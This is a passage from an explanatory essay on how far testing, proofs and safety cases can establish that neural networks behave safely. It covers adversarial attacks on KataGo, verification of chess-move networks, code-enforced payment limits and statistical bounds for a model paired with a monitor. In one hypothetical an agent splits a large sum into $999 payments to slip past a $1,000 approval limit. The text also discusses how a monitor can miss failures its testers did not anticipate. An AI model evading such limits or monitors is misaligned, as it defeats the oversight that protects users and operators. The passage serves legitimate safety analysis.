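The statistical part of the lesson applies beyond addition, because a rare class of inputs contributes little to an average on any task. The Go results show the same problem in a game with no simple formula for the right move. Wu and Hilton report a similar difficulty with *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Training on inputs found by one search method generally gives weak protection against inputs found by another. A deployed AI system also faces all four of the changes described above, since it may gain new users, be attacked, choose among its own plans and be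 used billions of times.

Most of the remedies don't apply to safety-critical systems. György and colleagues ask for correctness on every input only where rules determine the answer, as in tax law or insurance payouts. They add that if a system reasoned flawlessly, its designers wouldn't have to decide which failures are acceptable. For harmful conduct, someone has to decide, because reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Testers of addition can generate sums with long carries, but there is no known equivalent class of inputs for harmful conduct. There is also no formula that reconstructs a safe action from the system's behaviour on random inputs.

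In some ways, though, safety is an easier goal than correctness. A sum has only one right answer, but a system that gets a doubtful request can usually refuse, ask a question or stop. It doesn't have to know the best action as long as it can detect that something is wrong. Relying on this is risky. KataGo remained confident while it was losing, so a fallback triggered by low confidence would not have been used.

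Serious harm may also require several bad decisions in a row, which is very unlikely if each is an independent mistake. But a single systematic error can cause all of them, so multiple safeguards are much less reassuring if nobody has checked whether they fail together.

Some parts of correct behavior can be defined exactly. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether a move is legal, even when the best move is unknown. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses this to search for errors in networks that generate chess moves. At each turn, an attacker picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Comparing this attacker with an opponent that plays random legal moves can show how much a random test would miss.

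Developers can enforce such rules with ordinary software as well as test for them. If an AI agent may not pay out more than $1,000 without approval, a few lines of code can block any larger unapproved payment, however the network behaves. This works for the same reason that a calculator solves addition, and it has a similar weakness. The code has to cover every way the agent could move money, including splitting a large sum into 20 payments of $999.

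### Matching the evidence to the claim

Engineers who have to justify using a dangerous system often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Stating both makes it harder to present evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What people can show now |
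|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy on a stated distribution | Random tests from that distribution, and a way to recognize wrong answers | This is routine. For a few very small networks, there are also proofs of average accuracy. |
| Failure rate in use below a limit r | About 3/r tests without a failure, on inputs that match actual use | One in a million is practical if software can check the answers. A few thousand checked runs support about one in a thousand. |
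| Correctness on a named class | A proof, or a test of every member of the class | This is possible for small classes, such as the 450,000 five-digit sums with a full-length carry. Nobody has shown it for rings in Go. |
| Correctness on every input | A proof, a test of every input, or a task that allows self-correction | This is possible for some tiny networks and for tasks such as modular multiplication. Nobody has shown it for a large language model. |

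Whether testing is enough depends on the standard. The limit for some nuclear protection systems is one failure in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claim that a system meets it. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot show that a system meets the much stricter standard for airliners.

A system facing an opponent has no fixed failure rate to limit, because the opponent chooses the inputs. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much computation a successful attack requires. Against the nine-round version of KataGo, 500 days of computing on one graphics chip produced an adversary that won more than 60% of games at 256 visits. This figure is only an upper limit on the computation needed, since a better method might need less. The computation also has to be done only once if other people can then copy the attack by hand.

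Engineers can reduce testing by adding a second layer of protection. Suppose a safety case requires a failure rate of at most one in ten million. Testing the model alone would take 30 million runs without a failure. Adding a separate monitor to catch the model's failures could cut this to 33,000 tests. If the model completes 30,000 runs without a failure, engineers can bound its failure rate at one in 10,000. If the monitor catches all of 3,000 sample failures, they can bound its miss rate at one in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in ten million, with at least 90% confidence that both hold.

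The 3,000 sample failures are the weakest part of the evidence, because the model produced none in its own 30,000 runs and the testers have to write them, provoke them or take them from other models. If the model's real failures are of a kind the testers didn't include, the monitor may miss every one. The evidence then supports only the limit from the model's own runs, which is one failure in 10,000.
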